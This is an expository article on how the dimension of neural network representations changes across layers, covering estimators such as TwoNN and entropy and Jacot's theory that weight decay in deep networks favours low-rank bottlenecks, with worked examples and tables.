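# Low-dimensional bottlenecks in deep networks: how the geometry of representations changes from layer to layer

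## Layers as clouds of points, and how their dimension is counted

A deep neural network is a function built from a sequence of simpler functions called layers. An image or a piece of text enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The last list is the output, such as a score for each category of object or a probability for each possible next word. The lists in between are the network's representations of the input. When many inputs pass through the network, each layer produces a cloud of points in a space with hundreds, thousands or even hundreds of thousands of coordinates. The points tend to lie near a much smaller set, such as a plane or a curved sheet, whose dimension changes from layer to layer. A low-dimensional bottleneck is a layer, or a run of layers, where this dimension is small.

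According to one theory, training pushes deep networks towards low-dimensional bottlenecks through most of their depth. Measurements on working networks have given conflicting results, partly because researchers use the word "dimension" for several different quantities and compute them on different clouds of points.

### The parts of a network

A plain layer multiplies the previous layer's vector a by a weight matrix W (a grid of adjustable numbers), adds a vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The new vector is then ReLU(Wa + b), and its entries are the layer's activations. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single one, because a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to one multiplication. Convolutional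 networks, a common design for images, restrict W so that the same small set of weights is used at every position in the image.

Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures the error on a set of examples. Weight decay, also known as L2 regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss equal to a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Among networks that fit the examples equally well, training with weight decay favours those with small weights. The theory of bottlenecks starts from this penalty.

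Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The new vector is a + f(a), where a is the input and f is the function the layer computes, so if f(a) is zero, the input passes through unchanged. Residual networks (ResNets), which process images, work this way, and so do transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token. Each layer adds two corrections to that vector, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a small network that acts on each token separately.

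### Three kinds of cloud

In an image network, each picture gives one point per layer, and the points from many pictures form that layer's cloud. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, examined these clouds in 14 image classifiers, using 500 pictures from each of seven categories. The number of coordinates per point changes greatly between layers. In VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections, each point has 802,816 coordinates after the first pooling layer and 4,096 just before the output.

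Each prompt produces one vector per token at every layer, so a study of text must choose which vectors to include. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses only the last token's vector. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so only the last one can carry information about the whole sequence. The model also uses its vector to predict the next token. Each cloud in the paper contains the last-token vectors from 10,000 20-token sequences.

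The alternative is to treat all the tokens of a single prompt as the cloud. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each and averaged the results.

Viswanathan and colleagues put the typical dimension at around 10 for the tokens of one prompt and around 40 for last tokens across prompts. Shuffling the words raises the dimension of the single-prompt cloud, but Cheng and colleagues found that it lowers the dimension of the last-token cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two clouds to shared meaning. The tokens of one coherent text share a subject and vary together, and shuffling disrupts this relationship. The last tokens of unrelated prompts have little in common, so their cloud reflects the mixture of texts in the corpus. A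 layer's dimension is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which points were measured.

### Straight directions and curved surfaces

A wire bent into a corkscrew has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on it. Its linear dimension is 3, because no line or flat plane contains it. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of cities on a globe, which have three coordinates in space although the surface they lie on has two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), the classical method for finding the straight directions along which data vary most, gives the right intrinsic dimension only when the data lie on a flat surface.

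In real networks, the gap between intrinsic and linear dimension can be large. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16 (the layer just before the output), Ansuini and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18, while PCA needed about 200 directions to account for 90% of the variance. The intrinsic dimension is how many ways a representation can vary locally. The linear dimension describes the space that the next layer's weight matrix acts on, because a matrix acts on straight directions.

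All the linear measures start from a matrix X that has one row for each point in the cloud and one column for each coordinate. The singular value decomposition of X finds a set of perpendicular directions in that space and gives each one a singular value σ, largest first. The square of a singular value is the sum of the squared coordinates of all the points along its direction. A direction's share of the total, p, is its σ² divided by the sum of all the σ².

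The rank is the number of singular values σ above zero. It counts a direction with very little variation the same as one with a lot, so any noise in the data inflates it. The participation ratio, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, weights the directions by size. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) lists it among the existing ways to estimate dimension. Matrix-based entropy also weights directions by size, but uses logarithms. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the form H = −Σ p log p, which is low when a few directions dominate. With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats, and e^H gives an effective number of directions.

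Two small examples show how far the measures can part. In both, the cloud has four singular values.

| Measure | Formula | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of σ above zero | 4 | 4 |
| PCA count | directions needed for 90% of Σσ² | 1 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1.06 | 4 |
| Matrix-based entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.16 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Effective directions | e^H | 1.2 | 4 |

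When the nonzero singular values are all equal, the rank and the effective number of directions are the same. When the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, their squares are 100, 1, 1 and 1, so the leading direction holds 97% of the total, and the cloud has rank 4 but only about 1.2 effective directions. Four perpendicular token vectors, one of length 10 and three of length 1, have these singular values, so one unusually long vector can bring the entropy of a cloud close to zero.

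The participation ratio and the entropy are closely related. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) treats matrix-based entropy as a family with an adjustable order α. Order 1 is the Shannon entropy above, and order 2, the collision entropy, is −log Σp². The participation ratio is e raised to the power of the collision entropy. But the participation ratio normally uses the covariance matrix, which measures variation around the average point, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues apply the entropy to the raw matrix. If the cloud sits far from the origin, the raw matrix has one dominant direction for that reason alone.

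### Counting from nearest neighbours

Estimating intrinsic dimension requires a method that works on curved surfaces. The most common one in this literature is TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, it uses only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes their ratio μ = r₂/r₁.

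The distribution of this ratio gives away the dimension. Draw a ball around the point that just reaches the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour lies somewhere inside, and if the points have even density at this small scale, every place inside is equally likely. The ratio exceeds some value μ only when the nearest neighbour falls within the smaller ball of radius r₂/μ. In d dimensions this smaller ball takes up a fraction μ^(−d) of the volume. The proportion of points with a ratio of at most μ is therefore

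F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

The distribution of the ratio depends only on d, not on the density. Half of the points have a ratio above 1.41 on a flat sheet, where d = 2, and above 1.035 when d = 20. In high dimensions, the first and second neighbours are almost equally far away.

The formula implies that the logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d. A cloud whose average log ratio is 0.05 has an estimated dimension of 1/0.05 = 20, and one with an average of 0.5 has dimension 2. Facco and colleagues instead sort the ratios, estimate F at each ratio as the proportion of points up to it, and fit a line to −log(1 − F) plotted against log μ. The slope of the line is d. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, this method returned 2.01. It is less steady when a few points have extreme ratios. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, the slope was 6.05 with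 all the ratios included and 22.16 after they discarded the largest tenth. They then made discarding that tenth their standard practice.

TwoNN is a special case of two other estimators. The older maximum-likelihood estimator of Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel uses k neighbours. It averages the logarithms of the ratios between the distance to the k-th neighbour and the distances to the k − 1 nearer ones, then takes the inverse. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that setting k = 2 gives TwoNN. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) built the other estimator, Gride, to measure dimension at a chosen scale, and describe it in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*. Gride compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th, so setting k = 1 gives TwoNN. For larger k there is no closed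 formula, so a computer has to search for the dimension d that makes the observed ratios most likely.

The estimated dimension depends on scale because real data contain noise. Doimo illustrates this with 20,000 points along a spiral in the plane, each displaced by a small random amount. The estimate is 2 when neighbours are closer together than the size of the displacement, but it falls to 1, the dimension of the spiral, when they are more than ten times that distance apart. Researchers therefore vary the size of the neighbourhood and look for a range over which the estimate stays steady. Cheng and colleagues pick that range by eye for each combination of model, text collection and layer.

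All three estimators tend to underestimate the true dimension when it is high, and Ansuini and colleagues treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound.

### From information to geometry

The word "bottleneck" came into this field from information theory. In 2000 Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck, a way to compress a variable X into a summary T that still predicts a second variable Y. The method uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The best summary minimises I(T;X) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight of prediction relative to compression. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep networks in 2015, with the input as X, the correct answer as Y and a layer's representation as T.

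*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) recounts a dispute over whether layers compress their input during training. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that training has two phases. In the fitting phase, a layer gains information about both the input and the answer. In the compression phase, it loses information about the input that the task does not need. Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018, reporting that the compression phase appeared in networks with an S-shaped nonlinearity but disappeared with ReLU.

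They also objected to mutual information as a measure. A trained network is deterministic, so a given input always produces the same activations. When inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between input and activations is therefore typically infinite, and a finite value reflects the rounding or artificial noise that the experimenter added. This is the more damaging of the two objections because changing the network would not resolve it.

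Petrini describes intrinsic dimension as another way to follow how a network discards irrelevant detail. Its advantage is that it stays finite and meaningful for a deterministic function. However, a geometric bottleneck doesn't prove that the network has lost information. A layer can in principle squeeze a cloud of points onto a thin curve without losing any, provided that different inputs still land on different points.

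### Three profiles across depth

With these tools, researchers have plotted dimension against depth in many networks, and three shapes recur.

The most common finding is that intrinsic dimension peaks partway through the network. In the VGG and ResNet families, Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 about a fifth to two fifths of the way through, then fell towards the output. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in all five language models they tested, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates in every layer. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

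Other measurements show a dip. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that matrix-based entropy drops in the middle layers of language models and recovers near the end. More recently, *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that entropy in Qwen3-4B starts high, falls and rises again, while in Llama 3.1 8B it falls sharply after the first layer and climbs to a maximum around layer 27. Doimo found that intrinsic dimension also reaches a minimum halfway through image GPT, a transformer that generates pictures, at the depth where pictures of the same class become one another's neighbours.

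Intrinsic dimension can also fall at every step through a network. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) reports this pattern in deep convolutional networks trained on artificial data with a built-in hierarchy. Ansuini and colleagues likewise saw no initial rise in a small network trained on handwritten digits.

Differences between networks cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B shows both a peak and a dip. Viswanathan and colleagues find that its intrinsic dimension peaks in the early to middle layers, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that its entropy collapses early and stays low through the middle. Both groups took all the tokens of one prompt as their cloud, but they used different texts. The theory predicts a fast drop to the bottleneck rank (the smallest number of coordinates through which the task can pass), a long flat stretch, and an expansion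 just before the output. The entropy curves roughly match this prediction, but the intrinsic dimension of the same model rises where the theory predicts it should be low.

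## Why weight decay in a deep network favours few dimensions

The profile that the theory predicts comes from the mathematics of weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) showed that the smallest penalty at which a very deep network can compute a given function is roughly the network's depth multiplied by a number of dimensions. The results cover networks that are fully connected (every entry of one layer feeds into every entry of the next), use ReLU or a similar nonlinearity, and have no skip connections.

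### The smallest weights for a given function

Different weights can compute the same function. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, give the example of a single ReLU unit, v · ReLU(wx). Halving v and doubling w leaves the function unchanged but can change the sum of squares. For example, v = 4 and w = 1 compute 4 · ReLU(x) with a sum of squares of 17, while v = 2 and w = 2 compute it with a sum of 8, the lowest possible.

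The representation cost R(f; L) is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of L layers, as wide as necessary, can compute the function f. Let C be the error on the training examples and λ the constant that multiplies the penalty. If a network computes f with needlessly large weights, switching to the cheapest weights for f lowers the penalty and leaves the error alone. The best achievable total is therefore the same whether one searches over weights W or over functions f:

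min over W of [C(f_W) + λ‖W‖²] = min over f of [C(f) + λR(f; L)].

Weight decay therefore favours functions with a low representation cost. The equation describes the best possible solution, but gradient descent may not reach it.

Training does not always need an explicit penalty on the weights to favour few dimensions. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the outputs grow, even after the network classifies every example correctly. Jacot cites earlier work showing that this loss also favours functions with a low representation cost.

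### Linear networks

For a network without the nonlinearity, which reduces to a single matrix A, there is an exact formula, which Jacot takes from a 2021 paper by Zhen Dai, Mina Karzand and Nathan Srebro:

R(A; L) = L · Σ s^(2/L).

The sum runs over the nonzero singular values s of A, which are the factors by which A stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. When L layers together scale one direction by s, the sum of their squared factors is smallest if each layer scales it by s^(1/L). That sum is then L · s^(2/L).

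For a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.25, the weight decay penalty at depth 2 is 2 × (4 + 1 + 0.25) = 10.5. At depth 20 it is 20 × (1.149 + 1 + 0.871), or about 60.4, which is close to the depth times the rank, 20 × 3 = 60. The penalty now hardly depends on the sizes of the singular values: the largest contributes 23.0 and the smallest 17.4, compared with 8 and 0.5 at depth 2.

Depth can therefore change which of two matrices has the smaller penalty. A matrix with one nonzero singular value, equal to 10, has a penalty of 20 at depth 2, almost twice that of the three-direction matrix. At depth 20 its penalty is 25.2, less than half that of the three-direction matrix. As the depth L goes to infinity, the penalty divided by L approaches the rank, because s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive s.

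### Two kinds of rank for nonlinear functions

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. The input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the function multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. This matrix, the Jacobian, describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. Jacot defines the Jacobian rank of a function as the largest rank its Jacobian has in any region, which is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can change when the input changes slightly.

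The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function splits into two piecewise linear steps, where the first reduces the input to k numbers and the second computes the output from them. For example, if a function turns 50 numbers into 50 others, but its outputs depend only on the sum of the inputs and the largest input, its bottleneck rank is at most 2.

The Jacobian rank cannot exceed the bottleneck rank, because every change in the output has to pass through the k numbers. It can be smaller, as in a function adapted from one of Jacot's examples. The function shrinks the larger of a point's two coordinates to the size of the smaller, keeping both signs, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 1) and (−1, 2) becomes (−1, 1). Every point in the plane lands on an X formed by two diagonal lines. A small change in the input moves the output only along one arm of the X, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But points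 already on the X stay where they are, so each of them needs different values of the k numbers. Four arms that meet at a point do not fit on a line without overlapping, so one number is not enough and the bottleneck rank is 2.

### The price of copying

Jacot finds an upper limit on the representation cost of a function with bottleneck rank k by building a network of depth L that computes it.

1. The first few layers compute g, leaving k numbers. Adding a constant makes all k numbers positive, which is possible because the inputs come from a bounded region.
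2. Most of the layers then copy the k numbers. The weight matrix is the k-by-k identity matrix, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The identity matrix contains k ones, so each copy adds k to the sum of squared weights.
3. The last few layers compute h and undo the added constant.

If g takes L_g layers with weights W_g, and h takes L_h layers with weights W_h, the total cost is

‖W_g‖² + k(L − L_g − L_h) + ‖W_h‖².

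The penalties for g and h stay fixed as the network gets deeper. Suppose each takes three layers and has a penalty of 30, and k is 2. A network with 10 layers then has a total penalty of 68, or 6.8 per layer. The penalty per layer falls to 2.48 with 100 layers and 2.05 with 1,000. Making the layers wider adds no penalty, because the extra entries can have zero weights.

Copying d numbers through a layer adds d to the weight penalty, so surplus layers add the least where the representation has the fewest dimensions. This informal argument suggests that the best network has a long run of copying layers at the smallest dimension, k, and does the rest of its computation in the layers before and after them. A skip connection changes the calculation because it copies its input without using any weights. Boix-Adsera (2025) works out the penalty for residual networks in *On the inductive bias of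 infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*.

### The sandwich theorem

The linear formula gives a lower limit on the sum of squared weights. Within a single region, each ReLU multiplies its input by either 1 or 0, so the whole network acts like a deep linear network with some weights set to zero. The product of that network's weight matrices is the Jacobian. The sum of squared weights must therefore be at least L · Σ s^(2/L), where s runs over the singular values of the Jacobian. As the depth L grows, this bound divided by L approaches the rank of the Jacobian.

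Together the two limits form what is often described as a sandwich:

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f; L)/L ≤ bottleneck rank.

If the two ranks are equal, the theorem gives the limit exactly. This happens, for example, when the function is a linear map with an invertible change of coordinates before and after it. For the X-shaped function above, the theorem only places the limit between 1 and 2. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. The limit shares some properties with rank. For example, its value for a sum of two functions is at most the sum of its values for each, but Jacot could not prove that it is always a whole number.

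Ongie and Parhi report that the conjecture was still open in June 2026, and that even the existence of the limit was unproved. They add that the upper and lower bounds hold whether or not the penalty includes the constants b added in each layer. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) proves similar bounds for convolutional networks, using its own version of the bottleneck rank, and leaves the same part of the conjecture unproved.

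### Why a very deep network should use too few dimensions

The theory implies that in a deep enough network, the best solution would use only one dimension, even when the task needs more. A network could fit any finite set of examples through a single dimension by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two examples coincide, then using a piecewise linear function to send each point to the correct output. By the copying argument, the weight penalty for this is about one unit per layer plus a constant that depends on the examples. At great enough depth, that penalty must be smaller than the penalty for a function that uses two or more dimensions. Linear networks do not have this problem, because a linear map of rank 1 generally cannot fit data that need a higher rank.

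A one-dimensional fit becomes less favourable as the number of examples, N, grows. If the true function has rank k, the correct outputs are spread over k dimensions, and a one-dimensional fit has to pass a curve through all N of them. Jillian Beardwood, J. H. Halton and J. M. Hammersley proved in 1959 that the length of the shortest such curve through random points grows in proportion to N^(1 − 1/k). For 10,000 random points in a unit square, the shortest path is about 70 units long.

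The function traces this curve while its input moves along a straight segment between two of the examples. The segment is no longer than the greatest distance between any two inputs, so the function must be very steep somewhere. If it stretches the segment by a factor s at that place, the lower limit on its cost is L · s^(2/L). This is never less than L + 2 log s, where log is the natural logarithm. Since s grows at least like N^(1 − 1/k), the cost beyond one unit per layer grows at least like

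2(1 − 1/k) log N.

For a two-dimensional task with 10,000 examples, this excess is log 10,000, or about 9.2.

We can estimate the crossover depth by comparing the weight-decay penalties of the one-dimensional fit and the true two-dimensional function. The penalty is about 2L for the true function. For the one-dimensional fit with k = 2, it is at least L · N^(1/L), leaving out constants.

| Depth L | True function, 2L | One-dimensional fit, at least |
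|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 25.1 |
| 13 | 26 | 26.4 |
| 14 | 28 | 27.0 |
| 20 | 40 | 31.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 60.1 |

The two columns cross just after 13 layers, at a depth of log₂ N. The simpler expression L + log N would put the crossover at about 9 layers, but it is accurate only when the network is much deeper than log N. Both figures are rough. Including the fixed penalty for computing the true g and h would make the crossover shallower, while a real one-dimensional fit probably has a higher penalty than its lower limit, which would make the crossover deeper.

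More data raises the crossover depth only slowly. By the same estimate, the two-dimensional function still has the lower weight-decay penalty at 30 layers only with about a billion examples. Jacot concludes that the best solution has the true dimension within a range of depths that widens as the dataset grows. A shallower network may use too many dimensions and a deeper one too few.

### Why training does not find the one-dimensional fit

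In practice, training does not seem to produce fits with too few dimensions. Jacot never saw gradient descent reach one, even in very deep networks. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) reports the same for every network that fitted its data. The only networks with too few dimensions had failed to learn the task. In one experiment, the weights of every network deeper than 25 layers shrank to zero. Networks with too many dimensions were common, but greater depth seemed to make them less so.

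The 2023 paper offers two explanations. The first is the penalty on steepness described above, but this applies only up to the crossover depth and assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest penalty. The second is that one-dimensional fits lie in narrow valleys of the loss, where a small change in the weights changes the outputs a lot. Gradient descent with step size η is stable only where the curvature of the loss is below 2/η, so large steps carry it out of a narrow valley.

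To measure this sensitivity, Jacot uses the neural tangent kernel, which sums the squared responses of the outputs to changes in each weight. Its normal size is proportional to the depth. For a one-dimensional fit with total cost L + c, the paper proves that at some input the kernel is at least proportional to

L · e^(−c) · N^(4 − 4/k).

In a one-dimensional fit, c must be at least about 2(1 − 1/k) log N. Unless c is at least twice that minimum, the kernel grows as a power of N, which makes the fit very sensitive.

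The sensitivity argument applies at any large depth and does not assume that training finds the best solution, so it explains very deep networks better. But it covers only fits through a single dimension. Weight decay can explain why a deep network sheds surplus dimensions, but not why it keeps the ones it needs, and Jacot leaves open why training also avoids a fit with, say, three dimensions when the task needs five.

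### Class boundaries and autoencoders

A classifier's bottleneck rank also affects the shape of the region it assigns to each class. If everything passes through a single number, the classes occupy intervals on a line, where each boundary point has only two sides, so three classes can never meet at a point. Jacot tested this in 2022 with four classes of points in the plane, each shaped like an inverted S and placed side by side. Networks with 2 layers produced points where three classes met, and networks with 9 layers did not. Switching weight decay on or off made little difference, as expected from the argument about cross-entropy.

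This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one small task. Because the classes lay in a row, one number was probably enough to tell them apart, so the deep networks may simply have found the right dimension. Rank 1 rules out triple meeting points, but a function of higher rank could lack them too, so their absence doesn't prove that the rank is 1.

The other experiment used autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Suppose the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in a larger space and the network has learned a function of rank k. The function must map each point on the surface to itself, so its output can vary only in the k directions along the surface. Near the surface it therefore acts as a projection and removes noise that pushes a point off the surface, even though the network never trained on noisy examples.

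Jacot's deep autoencoders behaved this way. One denoised images of handwritten digits, and another moved random points in the plane onto the curve its training data came from. A shallow autoencoder trained on the same curve did not do this. The curve is a more informative test than the class boundaries because its dimension is known to be 1.

These networks were all fully connected and trained with weight decay and Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. When the weight decay was weak, the error fell quickly and then the weights shrank very slowly. Jacot usually stopped training before the weights had settled, so the effects appeared in networks that had not reached the smallest weights the theory assumes.

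### What later work has added

Ongie and Parhi have extended the lower bound from piecewise linear functions to all functions with bounded steepness. For this wider class, they define a function's cost using networks that approximate it ever more closely. It is unknown whether the bottleneck rank still gives an upper bound.

They also proved that at depths greater than 2, the average of two functions can have a larger weight penalty than either function. For example, one linear map keeps the first coordinate of a point and sets the second to zero, and another does the reverse. Each has a penalty of 1 per layer at any depth. Their average halves both coordinates, and its penalty per layer is 1 at depth 2 but 1.87 at depth 20, because it uses two directions. Ongie and Parhi proved a similar result for ReLU networks with at least two inputs and two outputs, starting from an initial proof by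 ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

Training may not find the optimal weights, because gradient descent can stop at any stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) gives an upper bound on how far a weight matrix at such a point can be from having rank K. The bound is proportional to the spread remaining within clusters of representations in earlier layers, divided by the strength of the weight decay. Tighter clusters or stronger weight decay therefore force the matrix closer to rank K.

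In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) proved that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay has a low-rank bias at its stationary points. Earlier proofs had dealt with an idealised version that takes infinitely small steps. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also found a practical use for this bias. If one network's training inputs are nearly perpendicular to another's, adding the two networks' weights gives a single network that performs as well on each training set as the network originally trained on it.

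Depth has a similar effect in a simplified model of training. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies networks in which the first representations are free variables instead of computed from data. With 16 classes, the effective rank of the average outputs after long training fell steadily as the number of layers increased. In another test, with ten classes and three layers, training often ended at a low-rank solution even though a higher-rank one separated the classes by a wider margin. The paper also suggests that larger starting weights may lead to a higher final rank.

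Experiments support the role of weight decay. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) describes networks trained to predict continuous quantities, such as a person's age from a photograph or the actions of a simulated robot. In the layers nearest the output, nearly all the variation lay in as many directions as there were numbers to predict. When those numbers were related and had fewer underlying dimensions, the variation lay in that smaller number of directions. Neither pattern appeared without weight decay. These results support the theory's account of how many dimensions remain, but give less support to its account of where this happens, since the copying argument puts the low-dimensional layers in the middle of the network rather than near the output.

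*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay lowers the rank of the weight matrices, until it is so strong that all the weights collapse towards zero. Moderate weight decay could improve performance on new data. Networks with very strong weight decay still worked on new data, despite their much lower rank.

Low rank may also reduce the amount of data a network needs. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) proved that for a network of width W and depth L whose weight matrices have rank r, the number of examples that guarantees good performance on new data grows roughly as W · r · L². In guarantees based on counting weights, that number grows as W² · L². For a network of width 1,000 and rank 10, the low-rank guarantee requires about 100 times fewer examples, ignoring constants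 and logarithmic factors.

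## What has been proved about the layers, and tests with a known answer

The limits on representation cost apply to the total squared weights of a network and don't determine what any single layer looks like. In 2023 Jacot worked out the cost more precisely and proved that when the total is close to its minimum, most of the weight matrices have low rank. Inferring low-dimensional representations from low-rank weights requires a further assumption about training. Small networks trained on tasks with a known dimension show much of the predicted shape.

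### Three terms in the cost

Let R0 be the limit of R(f; L)/L, the quantity that lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. Jacot expands the cost around infinite depth:

R(f; L) = L · R0 + R1 + R2/L + smaller terms.

For linear networks, the three terms follow from the exact formula L · Σ s^(2/L), because for large L

s^(2/L) ≈ 1 + (2/L) log s + (2/L²)(log s)².

Adding this up over the nonzero singular values and multiplying by L makes R0 the rank, R1 twice the logarithm of the product of those singular values, and R2 equal to 2 Σ (log s)². At depth 20, the expansion comes close to the exact cost for both of these matrices:

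| Singular values | L · R0 | R1 | R2/L | Total | Exact cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0.25 | 60 | 0 | 0.38 | 60.38 | 60.38 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.61 | 0.53 | 25.14 | 25.18 |

The first matrix has an R1 of zero because it stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and shrinks another by the same factor, and these cancel in the product. Only R2 reflects the distortion, and its share of the cost shrinks as the network gets deeper.

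Nonlinear functions have no exact formula, so the expansion is an approximation modelled on the linear case. Jacot proved that R1 is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values, at every input where the Jacobian's rank equals R0, the function's dimension count. R1 therefore measures irregularity. For example, if a function of rank 2 stretches both directions tenfold at some input, its R1 is at least 2 log 100, or about 9.2.

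R1 also depends on curvature. Suppose a network only has to copy points that lie on a shallow arc. One number locates each point, so R0 is 1. But the copying layers need the least weight when the points lie on a straight line, so the network has to straighten the arc and bend it back at the end. Jacot proved that when the two kinds of rank agree, copying a cloud of points has an R1 of zero only if the cloud spans a flat space whose dimension equals that rank and can be placed, without distortion, where no coordinate is negative. The theory therefore predicts that the middle layers have a low linear dimension, not just a low intrinsic dimension.

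### How depth sets the balance

If R2 and the smaller terms are negligible, training with weight decay of strength λ amounts to minimising

C(f) + λL · R0(f) + λ · R1(f),

where C is again the training error. Depth multiplies only R0, so a deeper network puts more emphasis on few dimensions and less on smoothness.

If R0 is always a whole number k, the problem splits into two steps. The first is to find, for each k, the function of that rank with the best combination of error and R1. The second is to add λLk to each result and pick the smallest total. The first step does not depend on depth, so the same function should be a solution at many depths, with squared weights that grow linearly with slope k.

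Jacot tested this on artificial data with a true rank of 2. Each example began as 8 random numbers. One random function turned all 8 into an input of 20 numbers, and another turned the first 2 into an output of 20 numbers. A network that predicts the output from the input therefore needs to carry only 2 numbers through its middle layers.

To find the rank of each trained network, Jacot counted the singular values above 0.1 in its middle weight matrix. As depth increased, the count fell in steps from 3 to 2 to 1. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and left every weight at zero. Within each step, the squared weights grew linearly with depth L at the predicted slope: 3L + 32 for rank 3, 2L + 34 for rank 2 and L + 25 for rank 1. Extra layers lengthened the low-rank stretch in the middle and changed the two ends little.

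The experiment supports the expansion more firmly than the idea that training finds the right rank. Only one range of depths gave rank 2, and the rank-1 networks did not fit the data. The lines for ranks 3 and 2 cross at a depth of 2, so the deeper rank-3 networks had larger weights than a rank-2 solution would have needed. With λ at 0.001, the difference in penalty was only about 0.008 at 10 layers. A slightly better fit could have offset that difference, or training could have stopped at a local minimum.

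Jacot considers too many dimensions less harmful than too few, because a higher-rank function can approximate a lower-rank one as closely as desired, while a lower-rank function must be pathological to approximate a higher-rank one that well. Weaker weight decay should in theory avoid solutions that fail to fit the data.

### Most weight matrices have low rank

The theorem about individual layers starts from a network whose squared weights add up to at most kL + c, and whose Jacobian has rank k at some input. Let D be the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values at that input. For any fraction p, Jacot proved that all but pL of the layers have a weight matrix within a squared distance of

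(c − 2 log D) / (pL)

from a matrix with k singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between entries.

The proof works like a budget:

1. As in the lower limit on the cost, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with some entries set to zero. D therefore cannot exceed the product of the k largest singular values of every layer.
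2. Taking logarithms, the sum of 2 log s over these leading singular values is at least 2 log D.
3. Subtracting this sum and kL from the squared weights leaves at most c − 2 log D. Each leading singular value uses up s² − 1 − 2 log s of that remainder, which is never less than (s − 1)². Each of the other singular values uses up s².

The remainder does not grow with the depth L, so in a very deep network most layers can have only a small share of it. The singular values in those layers differ from 1 or 0 by an amount that shrinks like 1/√L.

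The theorem's guarantee is weak at ordinary depths. If k = 2 and c = 34, as in the fitted line for rank 2, and D = 1, it guarantees that half the layers of a 20-layer network are within a squared distance of 3.4 from the ideal matrix. A matrix of zeros would meet this bound, since its squared distance is 2. With 10,000 layers, the theorem guarantees that 90% of them are within a squared distance of 0.034. The pattern in Jacot's small networks is therefore much cleaner than the theorem guarantees.

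The theorem applies only to networks without skip connections, whose weights must be small enough but need not be the smallest possible. It also covers only functions for which the cost per layer matches the Jacobian rank. If the X-shaped function described earlier has a cost of 2 units per layer, as Jacot's conjecture implies, the theorem does not cover it. Peter Sukenik found an error in Jacot's original proof and suggested how to fix it.

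The theorem also does not establish where the exceptional layers are. Jacot notes that a network could have several bottlenecks with higher-dimensional layers between them. The prediction that the exceptions are at the two ends comes from the copying construction and experiments.

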